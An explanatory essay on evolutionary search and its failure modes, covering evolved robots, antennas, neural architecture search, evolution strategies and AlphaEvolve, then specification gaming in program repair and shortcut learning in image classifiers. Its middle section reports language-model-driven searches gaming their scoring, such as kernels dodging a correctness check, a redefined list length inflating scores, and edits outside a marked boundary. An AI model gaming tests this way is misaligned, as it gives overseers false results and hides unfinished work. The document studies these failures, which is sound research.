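*Evolving Controllers for Physical Multilegged Robots* gives another example of robustness. Its walking controller, evolved in simulation, also worked on a real robot, which walked straight on both linoleum and carpet. The controller kept working when the motors' top speed fell by 60%, because it slowed all the legs together. A hand-designed controller failed at a reduction of 10%, though a more careful designer might have done better.

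### An antenna in orbit

NASA's Space Technology 5 mission, which launched three small satellites in 2006, used an evolved antenna. In later runs of the search, each candidate was a list of instructions for extending and bending a wire. A simulator calculated how strongly the antenna would send and receive in each direction, and the score measured how well this met the mission's requirements. The resulting antenna looks like a badly bent paperclip. When a new planned orbit changed the directions the antenna had to cover, the team evolved a replacement in about a month.

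Evolutionary search suited this problem well. The physics of antennas is well understood, so the simulated score closely reflected how well a design would do the intended task. Engineers could also build the winning design and measure it before launch, which let them check that it worked without having to explain its shape.

According to Salon's *When machines breed* (2004), Jason Lohn, who worked on the antenna, also pointed out that several evolutionary algorithms had arrived at designs other inventors had already patented. So at least some evolved designs were ones that human engineers had thought worth protecting. The article also reports that Jon Bird and Paul Layzell often could not work out how their evolved oscillators functioned, even when the circuits kept to the rules.

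### Evolving classifiers and their weights

The best-known successes of evolutionary search in perception date from the late 2010s. *Large-Scale Evolution of Image Classifiers* (2017), by Esteban Real and colleagues at Google, started with a population of very simple networks. Mutations added or removed layers, rerouted connections or changed the learning rate. Gradient descent then trained each network's weights, and the network's score was its accuracy on held-out images. The best network classified 94.6% of CIFAR-10's test images correctly. A follow-up in 2018 produced AmoebaNet, which was among the most accurate ImageNet classifiers of its time.

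It was less clear how much evolution itself contributed, because researchers had chosen such good building blocks for many of these searches that even random combinations performed well. In *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search* (2019), Liam Li and Ameet Talwalkar found that random search was competitive with leading methods on two standard benchmarks.

Evolution only had to choose the structure, which takes far fewer decisions than setting millions of weights. A simple example shows why mutation alone works poorly with that many weights. Suppose the loss is the sum of the squared errors of d weights, each off by 1, so it starts at d. A mutation adds a random number of typical size σ to every weight. This raises the loss by dσ² on average, with random variation of about 2σ√d around that average. Mutations lower the loss reasonably often only if σ isn't much larger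 than 1/√d. A lucky mutation then lowers the loss by about 1, however many weights there are.

If the search keeps only improvements and always uses the best σ, the average gain is about 0.4 per trial at the start, and halving the loss takes about 1.7 × d trials. That is about 170 trials for 100 weights and about 100 million for AlexNet's 60 million. On this loss, gradient descent with the right learning rate would reach the minimum in one step. Real losses are less regular, but the gradient still shows which way to change each weight, while testing a mutation gives one number for all the weights together.

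### Estimating a gradient from scores

A search that keeps only the winner makes little use of the other scores. *Evolution strategies*, in the form that became popular in machine learning in 2017, use all of them to estimate a gradient:

gradient of the score ≈ (1/(nσ)) × the sum over all n mutants of F(θ + σε) × ε

Here θ is the list of weights, ε is a fresh list of random numbers for each mutant, σ sets the size of the mutations, and F is the score. The update moves the weights more strongly toward high-scoring mutants than toward low-scoring ones. The formula estimates the slope of the average score in a small neighborhood of θ, and this slope exists even if F itself jumps.

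For example, the five mutants from the three-point problem had changes of −0.6, −0.2, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.7, so σ² is about 0.2, and their average loss was 6.03. Subtracting this average from each loss, a common way to reduce noise, then multiplying each result by that mutant's change and adding the products gives −8.67. Dividing by nσ², which is 5 × 0.2 = 1, leaves the estimate at −8.67. The true gradient was −9.33. With the same learning rate of 0.05, the weight would move to 1.43 instead of 1.47.

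Evolutionary search is easy to run on many computers at once. Tim Salimans and colleagues at OpenAI pointed out in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning* (2017) that machines sharing their random seeds can reconstruct each other's mutations, so they need to exchange only their scores. Reinforcement learning can also use a score that can't be differentiated, but it usually varies the system's actions, whereas evolution strategies vary its weights and need no backpropagation.

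When a network has many weights, though, the estimate captures very little of the gradient. Thirty mutants of a network with a billion weights test thirty directions out of a billion, which on average capture 0.000003% of the gradient's squared length. Even so, *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned language models with billions of weights using populations of 30. The models learned to reach a target number by doing arithmetic on given numbers, and did better than models trained with standard reinforcement learning methods.

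This may be because a pretrained model already has most of the ability it needs. If only a few combinations of weights matter much for the new task, most other mutations do little harm, and the search has far fewer effective dimensions than the model has weights. That would not make small populations practical for training a model from scratch. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues, 2025) makes large populations more practical by building each mutation from two thin matrices. For a block of 4,096 × 4,096 weights, this can reduce the random numbers needed per mutation from 16.8 million to 8,192.

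### Letting a language model write the mutations

Random changes to the text of a program nearly always break it. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, has a language model write the changes instead. It repeats four steps:

1. Choose a program from the population, favoring high scores.
2. Show it to the language model, along with some earlier programs and their scores, and ask for an improved version.
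3. Run the new program and score the result.
4. Add the program and its score to the population.

The language model's weights stay the same during the search, so any learning is in the growing collection of programs. AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's 1969 method needs. It can also design classifiers. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) used it to improve a small network that uses a language model's internal activity to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and AlphaEvolve found a design that beat their baselines.

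Bhan, Raghuraman and colleagues (2026), in *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search*, applied OpenEvolve, an open-source program modeled on AlphaEvolve, to a problem about grids of 0s and 1s. They wanted as many 1s as possible without a forbidden block, which is any three rows and three columns with 1s at all nine places where they cross. Each candidate program had to build two grids. The first scored −1 if it contained a forbidden block. Otherwise it earned a point for every 1, and the total was doubled if it tied the best result so far and quadrupled if it beat that result. The second grid could contain forbidden blocks and earned up to half a point for having fewer of them than expected by chance. This gave the search partial credit, as the average voltages did in Thompson's experiment.

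For an 11 × 21 grid, the search found an arrangement of 116 ones with no forbidden blocks. This matches a proven upper limit, which settles the case. A random grid with that many ones would contain about 446 forbidden blocks on average. The researchers settled two other cases and gave lower bounds for 41 more, at $15 to $30 each. However, the search reached the known optimum in only four of seven test cases. The researchers knew of no earlier lower bounds for the open cases, so finding the first ones is weak evidence that those cases were hard. They also didn't test how well the language model would have done without evolution.

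### Whether the evolutionary part helps

Oved, Pony and colleagues made that comparison on five tasks in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (2026). Tokens are the chunks of text that a language model reads and writes, and their number largely determines what the model costs to run. The researchers ran three evolutionary systems 40 times on each task, for 200 rounds per run. As a baseline, they asked the same model, GPT-5-mini, for 8,000 programs per task, showing it only the task description each time.

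An evolutionary step used about six times as many tokens as an independent attempt, because its prompt included the current program and part of the archive. Comparisons that give both methods the same number of programs therefore give evolution a much larger token budget. The table shows the best evolved program's lead over the best independent one, as a range across the three systems.

| Task | Same number of programs | Same number of tokens |
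|---|---|---|
| Heilbronn triangle problem | 31% to 33% | 23% to 28% |
| Planning data broadcasts | 2% to 6% | −1% to 5% |
| Packing circles in a square | 2% to 4% | 1% to 4% |
| Scheduling transactions | 3% to 4% | 2% to 4% |
| Scheduling language-model requests | 0% | 0% |

Evolution had a large advantage only on the Heilbronn problem, where the goal is to place points in a triangle so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible. Oved and colleagues suggest that edits to a good program keep improving it on this problem, while on the other tasks a fresh attempt is almost as good and takes far fewer resources.

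They conclude that evolution's advantage is often an artifact of how the budget is counted, but their figures only partly support this. Counting tokens reduced the average advantage from 9% to 7%, and outside the Heilbronn problem there was little advantage to remove. The comparison also favors sampling in one respect, because the budget ended when the 8,000 samples ran out. By then evolution had used about a fifth of its recorded runs and was still improving, so longer searches might widen the gap. Repeating the two mathematical tasks with Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the same pattern, while results from a third model showed that the size of the advantage also depends on the model.

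In a companion paper, *Evolution or Illusion?* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026), the same researchers showed that a single run can be a poor guide to which evolutionary system is best. On the broadcast task, one system came last of the three when each had one run and first when each had forty. Gideoni, Risi and Gal express a similar doubt about evolution in the title of *Simple baselines are competitive with code evolution* (2026). Beck, Ogren and Kobren take a middle position in *Hill sampling for test-time scaling* (2026), with a method that drops the archive but still has the model edit the best verified solution so far.

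The language model may therefore deserve much of the credit for results like these. But picking the best of 8,000 independent programs also relies on a score, so dropping evolution doesn't remove the dependence on the fitness test. On the scheduling task, one evolutionary system appeared to beat sampling fivefold until Oved and colleagues found that its winning program had scheduled only 3 of the 300 transactions.

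## How search satisfies the score without doing the task

The scheduling program that handled only 3 of its 300 transactions is an example of an *exploit*, a solution that scores well on the fitness test without doing the intended task. Researchers call finding and using exploits reward hacking or specification gaming. An exploit requires a gap between the test and the task. The scoring formula may measure the wrong thing, the simulator may model the physics incorrectly, or the trials may contain an unintended pattern. Sometimes a candidate can even interfere with the scoring program.

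### Scores that measure the wrong thing

In 1994, Karl Sims simulated creatures whose bodies of connected blocks evolved together with the small neural networks that drove their joints. He scored movement on land by a creature's average ground speed over a life of ten simulated seconds, and he hoped to see limbs or snakelike motion. Instead he got tall, rigid creatures that scored well by falling over. Lehman and colleagues report that some added a somersault to the fall to get further.

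A rough calculation shows why height raised the score so much. Suppose a stiff tower of height h tips over about its base and then lies still. Its midpoint moves h/2 sideways, so its average speed over ten seconds is h/20. A 10-meter tower scores 0.5 meters per second and a 20-meter tower scores 1, with no control of the joints. Any mutation that makes the body taller raises the score a little, whereas walking raises it only once several joints move in a workable order. Sims removed the advantage by giving each creature time to settle before scoring began, so it had already used up the energy of its starting position.

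Peter Krcah later bred creatures for jumping, on a different simulation platform. His first score was the greatest height the creature's center of gravity reached. Creatures about 15 cm tall evolved to jump about 7 cm off the ground, but some runs produced a tall tower that scored well by standing still. Krcah therefore changed the score to the greatest distance between the ground and the block that had started lowest. A motionless tower would now score nothing, because its lowest block never leaves the ground.

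Some of the next creatures were extremely tall, and their scores were nearly ten times as high. Krcah found out why when he watched them move. Each had a few large blocks on top of a long, thin pole. It kicked the foot of the pole off the ground, fell head first, and swung the foot into the air. When a pole of length L turns upside down, its foot ends up about L above the ground, so a longer pole still scored higher. The new score required movement, but you can't tell from the height of one chosen block whether the whole body has left the ground, as it does in a jump.

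### Errors in the simulated world

Sims also evolved swimmers, and this time the fault was in the simulated physics. Some creatures twitched small body parts very fast and moved through the water at unrealistic speeds. A simulator moves time forward in small steps, and the simplest method, Euler's, treats speeds and forces as constant within each step. If a body part swings back and forth like a weight on a spring, each step multiplies its energy by 1 + (ωΔt)², where Δt is the length of the step and ω is the rate of swinging in radians per second. With steps of 0.01 seconds, a part that swings at ω = 1 gains only about 1% in energy over a second, while a part that swings at ω = 10 gains 170%. These figures are illustrative, but they fit the behavior of Sims's swimmers.

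Robert Feldt encountered a simpler error in 1997, when he evolved control software for the brakes that stop aircraft landing on a carrier. The plane hooks a cable attached to two drums, and the software varies the brake pressure on the drums. A good solution stops the plane quickly without putting too much stress on the aircraft, the cable or the pilot. Feldt expected good solutions to take many generations to evolve, but nearly perfect ones appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers.

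He could find no bug in the evolutionary algorithm, so he suspected the simulator. Its force calculation could overflow. A computer stores a number in a fixed amount of space, and a number too large for that space can roll over to zero, as a car's odometer does after it reaches all nines. The evolved controllers produced forces so large that the simulator sometimes recorded them as zero. Zero force means no stress, so the controllers got a perfect score for a landing that would have torn the plane apart. Brakes that apply no force can't slow a plane, so checking the recorded force against the deceleration might have caught the error.

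A team at the University of Freiburg used evolution strategies to train a network to play the Atari game Q\*bert, with the game's points as the score. In one solution, the player lured an enemy into jumping off the platform with it. The game awarded points for the enemy but didn't deduct a life, so the player could repeat this until the time limit of 100,000 frames.

The other bug was previously unknown, even to the original developers of Q\*bert, who had written a different version. After a particular sequence of moves the player completed the first level, but the game did not go on to the second. The platforms blinked, and the score climbed rapidly while the player wandered about. The game's counter resets after 99,999, and it rolled over many times. The best published score rose from about 24,000 to nearly a million, which a table of results would show as a fortyfold improvement in play.

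A trusted simulator can also fail in this way. William Punch and a group of physicists searched for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, using a well-vetted model of the forces between them. The search put all the atoms at the same point. After the physicists patched the model, the next results broke another physical law, and the physicists gave up the collaboration. People had presumably checked the model on arrangements that a physicist might propose, but an evolutionary search also tries others, for which the model's scores can be wildly wrong.

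### A pattern in the trials

Kai Olav Ellefsen, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune wanted to evolve networks that could learn during their lifetimes without forgetting what they already knew. Each network encountered a series of nutritious and poisonous objects, and received a reward or a punishment for each one it ate. The researchers had already closed one loophole by randomly changing which objects were edible in every generation, so evolution could not build the answers into the networks in advance.

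The best networks had almost no connections and ignored most of their sensory input, yet they still ate the food and refused the poison. They could do this because food and poison always alternated. A network could alternate between eating and refusing without identifying the objects, and it needed only its most recent reward to stay in step.

Here the score did measure correct choices, and nothing was wrong with the simulated world. Lehman and colleagues report that randomizing the order solved the problem, though the method of randomizing can matter. If the researchers shuffled ten foods and ten poisons, a network that always expected a change would be right 10 times out of 19 on average, slightly better than chance. Choosing each object by an independent coin toss would remove that advantage.

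### Counting the exploits in program repair

Researchers have counted exploits most carefully in automated program repair. The user supplies a faulty program and a set of tests, at least one of which the program fails. GenProg, the best-known evolutionary system of this kind, mutates the program and uses the number of tests each variant passes as that variant's fitness.

In one anecdote about GenProg, researchers at MIT Lincoln Labs gave it a faulty sorting program and tested whether the output was in order. GenProg made the program return an empty list, which contains nothing out of order. Other researchers scored candidates by comparing their output with correct answers stored in files. One candidate deleted the files, and the scoring program then gave perfect scores to that candidate and all the others. A third test limited how much processor time a program could use, and GenProg produced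 programs that slept forever, which takes almost no processor time.

GenProg's developers reported in 2012 that it had fixed 55 of 105 defects in large open-source programs. In *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) re-examined its patches, the code changes it proposed. They ran each patch on the original tests, compared the output with the correct output, and judged whether the patches that passed removed the defect. They did the same for AE, a related system, and for RSRepair, which uses random search instead of evolution.

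| System | Patches examined | Gave correct output on all tests | Actually correct | Passing patches that only removed functionality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 414 | 110 | 5 | 104 |
| RSRepair | 120 | 44 | 4 | 37 |
| AE | 54 | 27 | 3 | 22 |

GenProg's five correct patches fixed 2 of the 105 defects. For another 16 defects, it produced patches that passed the tests but were wrong. For the remaining 37 of the 55 defects it was reported to have fixed, no patch passed the tests.

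The scoring program had accepted the 304 failed GenProg patches because it checked for something weaker than correct output. For libtiff, a library for image files, 73 of the 78 test scripts checked only that the program ended with exit code 0, the usual signal that nothing went wrong. As a result, 137 bad patches passed. The other 167 were for the programming language PHP. The script that ran the PHP tests was written in PHP and ran on the patched version of PHP. A bad patch could therefore crash the script or make it exit early, and the program that read the result counted some of these failures as passes.

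The 105 wrong patches that did pass show a different weakness. Often only one test used the faulty feature, so a patch could pass by deleting the feature. In libtiff, a safety check against oversized numbers went off when it shouldn't have. The patches deleted the check, which reopened an old security hole that let a remote attacker run any code they chose. A human programmer would rarely do this, because they would know what the check is for even if no test covered it.

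Qi and colleagues then built Kali, a system that can only remove functionality, and it did at least as well on this benchmark as GenProg's evolutionary search. Kali found correct patches for 3 of the defects and patches that passed the tests for 27, compared with 2 and 18 for GenProg.

Fixing a flawed test doesn't guarantee that a search will then solve the task. Qi and colleagues repaired GenProg's scoring scripts, added a test that exposed each wrong patch, and reran GenProg on the defects it had patched incorrectly. It produced 13 new patches for two defects, all of them incorrect. After the researchers added two more tests to rule those out, it produced no patches. They suggest that GenProg's mutations may be unable to produce a correct patch for most of these defects, or that its search is too inefficient to find one.

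The study's findings call for some caution because two of its four authors, Long and Martin Rinard, were developing competing repair systems. But the benchmark came from GenProg's developers, and the researchers published a test exposing the fault in each wrong patch they analyzed, so anyone could check their verdicts. They also found that 36 of the 105 "defects" were deliberate changes in functionality, not bugs. This makes the benchmark a poor guide to how often GenProg could repair real bugs, but it doesn't affect the evidence that the patches were faulty.

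*Automatic Repair of Real Bugs* (2015) reports similar results from a trial of repair systems on Java programs. The researchers checked 84 patches by hand and found that the systems had correctly fixed nine bugs. They too blamed tests that trivial wrong patches could pass. This evidence is less direct because they had to rewrite GenProg and Kali for Java, and only one person judged each patch.

Researchers changed their standards afterwards. According to *Evaluating Representation Learning of Code Changes for Predicting Patch Correctness* (2020), they now call a patch that passes the tests *plausible* and reserve *correct* for one that does what the developers intended. *On Reliability of Patch Correctness Assessment* (2018) reports that in newer studies, researchers either inspect the patches themselves or run a second, independently generated set of tests. In June 2025, the conference that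 had published the reanalysis held a most-influential-paper talk on it.

### When a language model writes the changes

Searches in which a language model writes the changes also find exploits. In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced a system that combined language models with evolutionary search to write CUDA kernels, the small programs that run on Nvidia's graphics chips. The company claimed speedups of 10 to 100 times for some operations. Outside users tried the kernels and did not get the claimed speedups. Sakana acknowledged that its system had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code, which let some kernels avoid the correctness check.

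*Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of 11 mathematicians who ran more than 2,300 experiments with AlphaEvolve over three months. AlphaEvolve cannot edit the evaluation function, but one mathematician found that it had created a new type of list and changed what "length" meant for that type. Python's standard length function calls a method that belongs to the object being measured. A program asked to find as many points as possible with some property could therefore return an object that held ten points but reported a length of 1,000. This would produce a false score without any change to the evaluation code.

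Bäuerle and colleagues call reward hacking a frequent failure pattern in AlphaEvolve experiments, though they don't give a rate. One participant said that often, when a run seemed to be going well, "it was cheating." Their software includes a second language model that reads each experiment's setup and looks for known loopholes before the search begins. It caught many common loopholes, but others appeared during the runs.

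An exploit doesn't have to be clever, however. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (Poudel, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used OpenEvolve to save memory in language models. A model stores numbers for every token it processes, and for long texts this store, the KV cache, can take up more memory than the model itself. The evolved programs selected which tokens to keep. Their score was the model's accuracy on a set of long-text questions using only those tokens.

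Two evolved programs appeared to score 95.6 with 88% of the cache discarded, almost matching the 95.7 the model scored with its full cache. The researchers found this suspicious, checked the tokens, and found that both programs were keeping all of them. The original code sorted the tokens so that the best k came last, then took the last k. A mutation had deleted the few characters that selected those k tokens, so the program returned the whole list, and the evaluator never checked its length. When the researchers restored the missing characters, the two programs scored 68.2 and 27.0, compared with about 70 for the best existing methods.

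The same exploit later displaced a real solution. In a longer run, where programs were supposed to discard 83% of the cache, OpenEvolve found a program at step 1,073 that scored 90.7, close to the 91.2 of the researchers' best policy. By step 1,264, another program had taken the lead with 95.6 by keeping the whole cache, and the search had dropped the earlier one. The mutation behind the exploit was in code that the language model was not supposed to edit. A comment in the file marked the boundary, but the instructions to the model didn't mention it, and OpenEvolve didn't reject edits outside it.

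Poudel and colleagues recommend using a more capable model to write the mutations because they think it would be more likely to stay within a boundary that nothing enforces. A more capable model may make fewer accidental deletions. But redefining the length of a list takes some knowledge of Python, so a more capable model might also be better at exploits of that kind. Bäuerle and colleagues think AlphaEvolve's exploits are particularly ingenious because a language model writes its code. Neither group compared weaker and stronger models on this point.

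### Why exploits are often easier to find

An exploit has to meet only the requirements that the test checks, not every requirement of the task. If the tests are right, every correct patch passes them, but so does any wrong patch that behaves correctly on the tested inputs. The more of these wrong patches there are, the more likely a search is to end up with one. Similarly, the light-seeking robots spun because a large share of the settings produced spinning.

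Long and Rinard (2016) measured this for program repair in *An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation*. They examined the patches that their systems, SPR and Prophet, could generate for the 69 real defects in the GenProg benchmark under 16 settings. For 45 defects, the systems could not generate a correct patch. Most of the others had at most one correct patch, and none had more than four. Wrong patches that passed all the tests were typically hundreds of times as common as correct ones, and sometimes a thousand times. If one correct patch and 200 wrong ones all pass the tests, a search that tries them in random order will reach the correct one first about 0.5% of the time.

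For PHP, the ratio was only in the tens, and for three PHP defects every passing patch was correct. Long and Rinard attribute this to PHP having at least ten times as many tests as any other program in the set. The comparison isn't controlled, since PHP may differ in other ways, but the result is what one would expect if more tests filter out more wrong patches.

Enlarging the search space made the problem worse. When Long and Rinard allowed more kinds of change, the search space contained correct patches for more defects, but the systems often found fewer of them. The systems had more candidates to test in the available time, and more wrong patches passed the tests before the search reached a correct one.

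A good inductive bias can also make up for a weak test. With its standard settings, Prophet could generate a correct patch for 19 of the defects, and for 15 of these the first patch to pass was correct. Prophet had learned from past human patches what good repairs tend to look like, and it tried the most promising candidates first. The tests could not distinguish the correct patches from the incorrect ones that passed, so Prophet chose correctly because of this learned bias. This is another counterexample to the claim that a system can never be better than its test.

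Exploits also often take fewer steps than real solutions. For most defects in the GenProg benchmark, the faulty program already passes every test but one. A half-finished repair therefore scores no better than no repair, so the score can't guide the search from one step to the next. The search can find only what a few random changes produce, and deleting a statement takes just one. In the cache experiments, three separate runs found the same short deletion, but only the longest of the three came close to the researchers' best policy. When an exploit takes many steps, each step may still raise the score, as each increase in height did for Sims's creatures.

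A suspicious result can also be a correct solution. Babak Hodjat once tested an evolutionary system on a signal-routing problem, and it returned solutions that seemed to have too few rules to work. He and his colleagues assumed that the scoring was faulty, but when they checked a solution on every possible case, it was right each time. It needed fewer rules because it relied on the order in which the software applied them.

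### What the anecdotes cannot show

A long list of exploits doesn't show that they are common. Lehman and colleagues gathered theirs by asking for surprising stories on the field's mailing lists, then chose 32 anecdotes from 90 submissions for what they call a "greatest hits" collection. Nobody knows how many experiments lie behind the 90 submissions, which would represent about 9% of 1,000 experiments but only 0.09% of 100,000. Lehman and colleagues, who are experienced in the field, judge that the most common kind of surprise in digital evolution is likely a gap between what researchers meant to select for and what they actually selected for. This doesn't establish how often experiments produce such a gap. They propose a survey to find out how often researchers are surprised.

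Later collections have the same limitation. *Specification gaming examples in AI*, Victoria Krakovna's 2018 list, draws on earlier lists and on examples that readers submit through a form. It includes only clear hacks, not solutions that are merely poor, so it can't be used to calculate what share of bad results are exploits. Dharna and colleagues present 26 anecdotes, 16 of them newly told by the scientists involved. They mostly leave out demonstrations staged to see whether a system will misbehave, which makes the cases more natural but still doesn't give a total to compare them with.

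The program repair studies do report a failure rate. Of the 110 GenProg patches that passed their tests, 95% were wrong. That figure comes from one system and one set of defects, and it would be a mistake to apply it to antennas or image classifiers, where the tests are different and people check the results in other ways.

Collections of anecdotes can also make exploits look rarer than they are, because they include only the exploits that someone noticed. A falling tower is easy to see on video, but a patch that deletes a safety check looks like a repair. GenProg's results were public for about three years, and other researchers cited its 55 repaired bugs as a success, before Qi and colleagues published their analysis of the patches.

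## How image classifiers learn the wrong cue

GenProg's wrong patches passed their tests because the tests didn't cover what the patches had broken. Similarly, image classifiers can pass their tests by learning a *shortcut*, a decision rule that works on data like the training data but fails when an accidental regularity in that data disappears. Geirhos and colleagues point out that animals learn shortcuts too. In one experiment, rats seemed to navigate a maze by distinguishing subtle shades of color, although rats have poor color vision. They were smelling the paint, and they lost the ability once the experimenters controlled for odor.

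A held-out test can detect that a program has only stored its training examples, but it usually can't detect a shortcut, because the test examples typically come from the same collection and contain the same regularities. In the stars-and-moons experiment, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. The network did very well on held-out images with the same arrangement, but did no better than chance once position no longer matched the category. At least three rules fit the original images: shape, position, and the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. No test with the same arrangement could have distinguished between these rules.

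### Cows, camels and their backgrounds

Suppose a collection has equal numbers of cow and camel photos. Grass appears in 95% of the cow photos and sand in 95% of the camel photos. A rule based only on the background is right 95% of the time, while one based only on the animal's shape is right 90% of the time because some animals are far away or partly hidden.

| Rule | Original photos | Same photos with backgrounds swapped |
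|---|---|---|
| Background | 95% | 5% |
| Shape | 90% | 90% |

Training favors the background rule because it scores higher, and a held-out test from the same collection ranks the rules in the same order.

If the two cues' errors are independent, using both is no more accurate than using the background alone. The background gives odds of 19 to 1 and the shape gives odds of 9 to 1, so when they disagree, the background is right 19 times for every 9 times the shape is. The most accurate combination therefore always gives the background's answer, and it also scores 5% after the swap. Shape affects only the confidence, which is 99.4% when the cues agree and 68% when they don't.

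The held-out test does contain evidence of the problem. Of the 1,000 test photos, 50 have an unusual background, and on those the background rule gets none right while the shape rule gets about 45. But the average score doesn't show this difference, and someone has to suspect the background before sorting the photos by it. If every cow stood on grass and every camel on sand, there would be no such photos. Collecting more photos from the same source wouldn't help either, because the proportion with unusual backgrounds would stay the same.

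### Why a network may prefer the weaker cue

In this example the score itself favors the background. Even if the shape rule were right 99% of the time, training might not favor shape. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) found that networks don't always favor the more reliable feature. It distinguishes a feature's *predictivity*, which is how reliably it indicates the label, from its *availability*, which is how easily a network can extract it from the input.

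Researchers made artificial data in which each example had a label of +1 or −1 and two hidden numbers. The "core" number had the same sign as the label 90% of the time, and the "shortcut" number matched the label's sign no more often than that. The researchers multiplied each number by its own random direction in 100 dimensions and added the results to produce the network's input. Making the shortcut's part of this sum larger made the shortcut more available to the network but no more predictive of the label.

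The researchers trained each network on 3,200 examples, then tested it on 900 combinations of the two numbers to see which one determined its answers. Some reliance on the shortcut was reasonable because the two numbers were correlated, so they compared each network's reliance with that of the statistically best classifier.

When both cues were right 90% of the time, the networks relied more on whichever was more available. When the difference in availability was large enough, they relied more on this shortcut even if it was less predictive. In tests with a shortcut that was right 85% of the time and 64 times as large, deeper networks were more biased toward it. Networks without a nonlinear function showed relatively little bias.

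Part of the explanation may be that gradient descent learns some cues faster than others. The gradient for a weight is proportional to its input, so if one input is four times as large as another, its weight initially moves four times as fast, and its contribution to the output grows sixteen times as fast. The larger cue may remove most of the loss before the smaller one has much influence. A linear model can correct the imbalance with more training, but a deep network may be able to reduce the remaining loss in other ways, such as by memorizing exceptions.

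Hermann and colleagues also analyzed very wide networks with one hidden layer. Under several simplifying assumptions, a linear network has no availability bias, while a network with the common nonlinear function from the first section is more sensitive to the feature with the larger value of

a × μ

where a is the feature's size in the input and μ is its average distance from zero, measured in standard deviations. A feature that is right 90% of the time has μ = 1.28, and one that is right 85% of the time has μ = 1.04. By this formula, the weaker feature has more influence once it is about 1.24 times as large. The result gives the direction of the bias and not how strong it will be in a trained network.

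In images, a cue can be more available simply because it is larger. The researchers trained ResNet-18, a standard convolutional network, on images of a circle and a square whose colors indicated the label. When the circle was sufficiently larger than the square, the network relied on the circle even if the square predicted the label more accurately. Backgrounds usually cover more of a photo than the object does, so they may have the same advantage.

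The researchers checked this with Waterbirds, a dataset that combines photos of birds with backgrounds of land or water. They kept the bird's predictivity at 99% and varied the background's. As the background became more predictive, accuracy on mismatched photos fell much further than it would have for the best possible classifier. Accuracy improved when they enlarged the bird or removed patches or color from the background. So a network can rely on a shortcut even when the intended cue would score better, and in that case its inductive bias is partly at fault, along with the test.

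### Texture and shape

Texture is the most widely discussed shortcut in object recognition. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018), Geirhos and colleagues tested people and networks on pictures whose shape and texture conflicted. Standard networks of the time classified a cat with the skin texture of an elephant as an elephant. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape about 96% of the time and ResNet-50, a standard network, about 22%. After training on a version of ImageNet with the textures replaced by those of random paintings, the same architecture chose the shape 81% of the time, so its preference for texture depended heavily on the training data.

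Larger models rely more on shape. A vision transformer with 22 billion parameters chose shape over texture 87% of the time, according to *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (2023).

Burgert and colleagues dispute the original diagnosis in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025). They argue that pictures with conflicting cues force a network to choose between them, and so don't measure how much it needs each one. They suppressed shape, texture and color separately and measured the effect on accuracy. Convolutional networks depended mainly on local shape (small pieces of outline), and newer architectures and training methods reduced this dependence. Both findings can be right, because a network that uses small pieces of outline may still choose the texture when a picture's overall shape conflicts with it.

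### Pneumonia at three hospitals

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, studied shortcuts in medical images using 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and a patient network in Indiana. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a network scores a random X-ray with pneumonia higher than a random one without it. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

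A network trained on X-rays from NIH and Mount Sinai had an AUC of 0.931 on held-out X-rays from the two hospitals combined, but 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana. Its AUC was also lower on each training hospital separately, at 0.805 for Mount Sinai and 0.733 for NIH.

The difference in pneumonia rates explains this. At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of X-rays were labeled as showing pneumonia, compared with only 1.2% at NIH. As a result, 91% of the pneumonia cases in the pooled data came from Mount Sinai, and 80% of the other X-rays came from NIH. A rule that ranks every Mount Sinai X-ray as more likely to show pneumonia than every NIH one has an AUC of 0.861, even though it uses no information about the lungs.

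To use this rule, a network has to recognize the hospital. The researchers trained a separate network to do so, and it identified 99.95% of the NIH images and 99.98% of the Mount Sinai ones. One clue was a metal token that technicians place at the edge of the picture to mark left and right. Covering the token would not have solved the problem, because when the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of about 36 were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

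This showed that the information was available, but not that the pneumonia network used it. The researchers therefore built five training sets, each with 10,000 patients from each hospital and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. They varied only how the pneumonia cases were split between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Rate at NIH | AUC on new X-rays from both | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
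| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When pneumonia was equally common at the training hospitals, so that knowing the hospital didn't help predict the diagnosis, the network did about equally well on familiar and unfamiliar hospitals. The more the rates differed, the better the network did on the usual held-out test, but its results in Indiana were worse than with equal rates. Someone choosing a training set by the held-out test would have picked the one with the lowest AUC in Indiana.

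The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 of the X-rays from there showed pneumonia. Pooling the NIH and Mount Sinai data seems to have helped somewhat, despite the shortcut. In Indiana, the pooled network had an AUC of 0.815, compared with 0.725 for networks trained only on NIH data and 0.756 for those trained only on Mount Sinai data.

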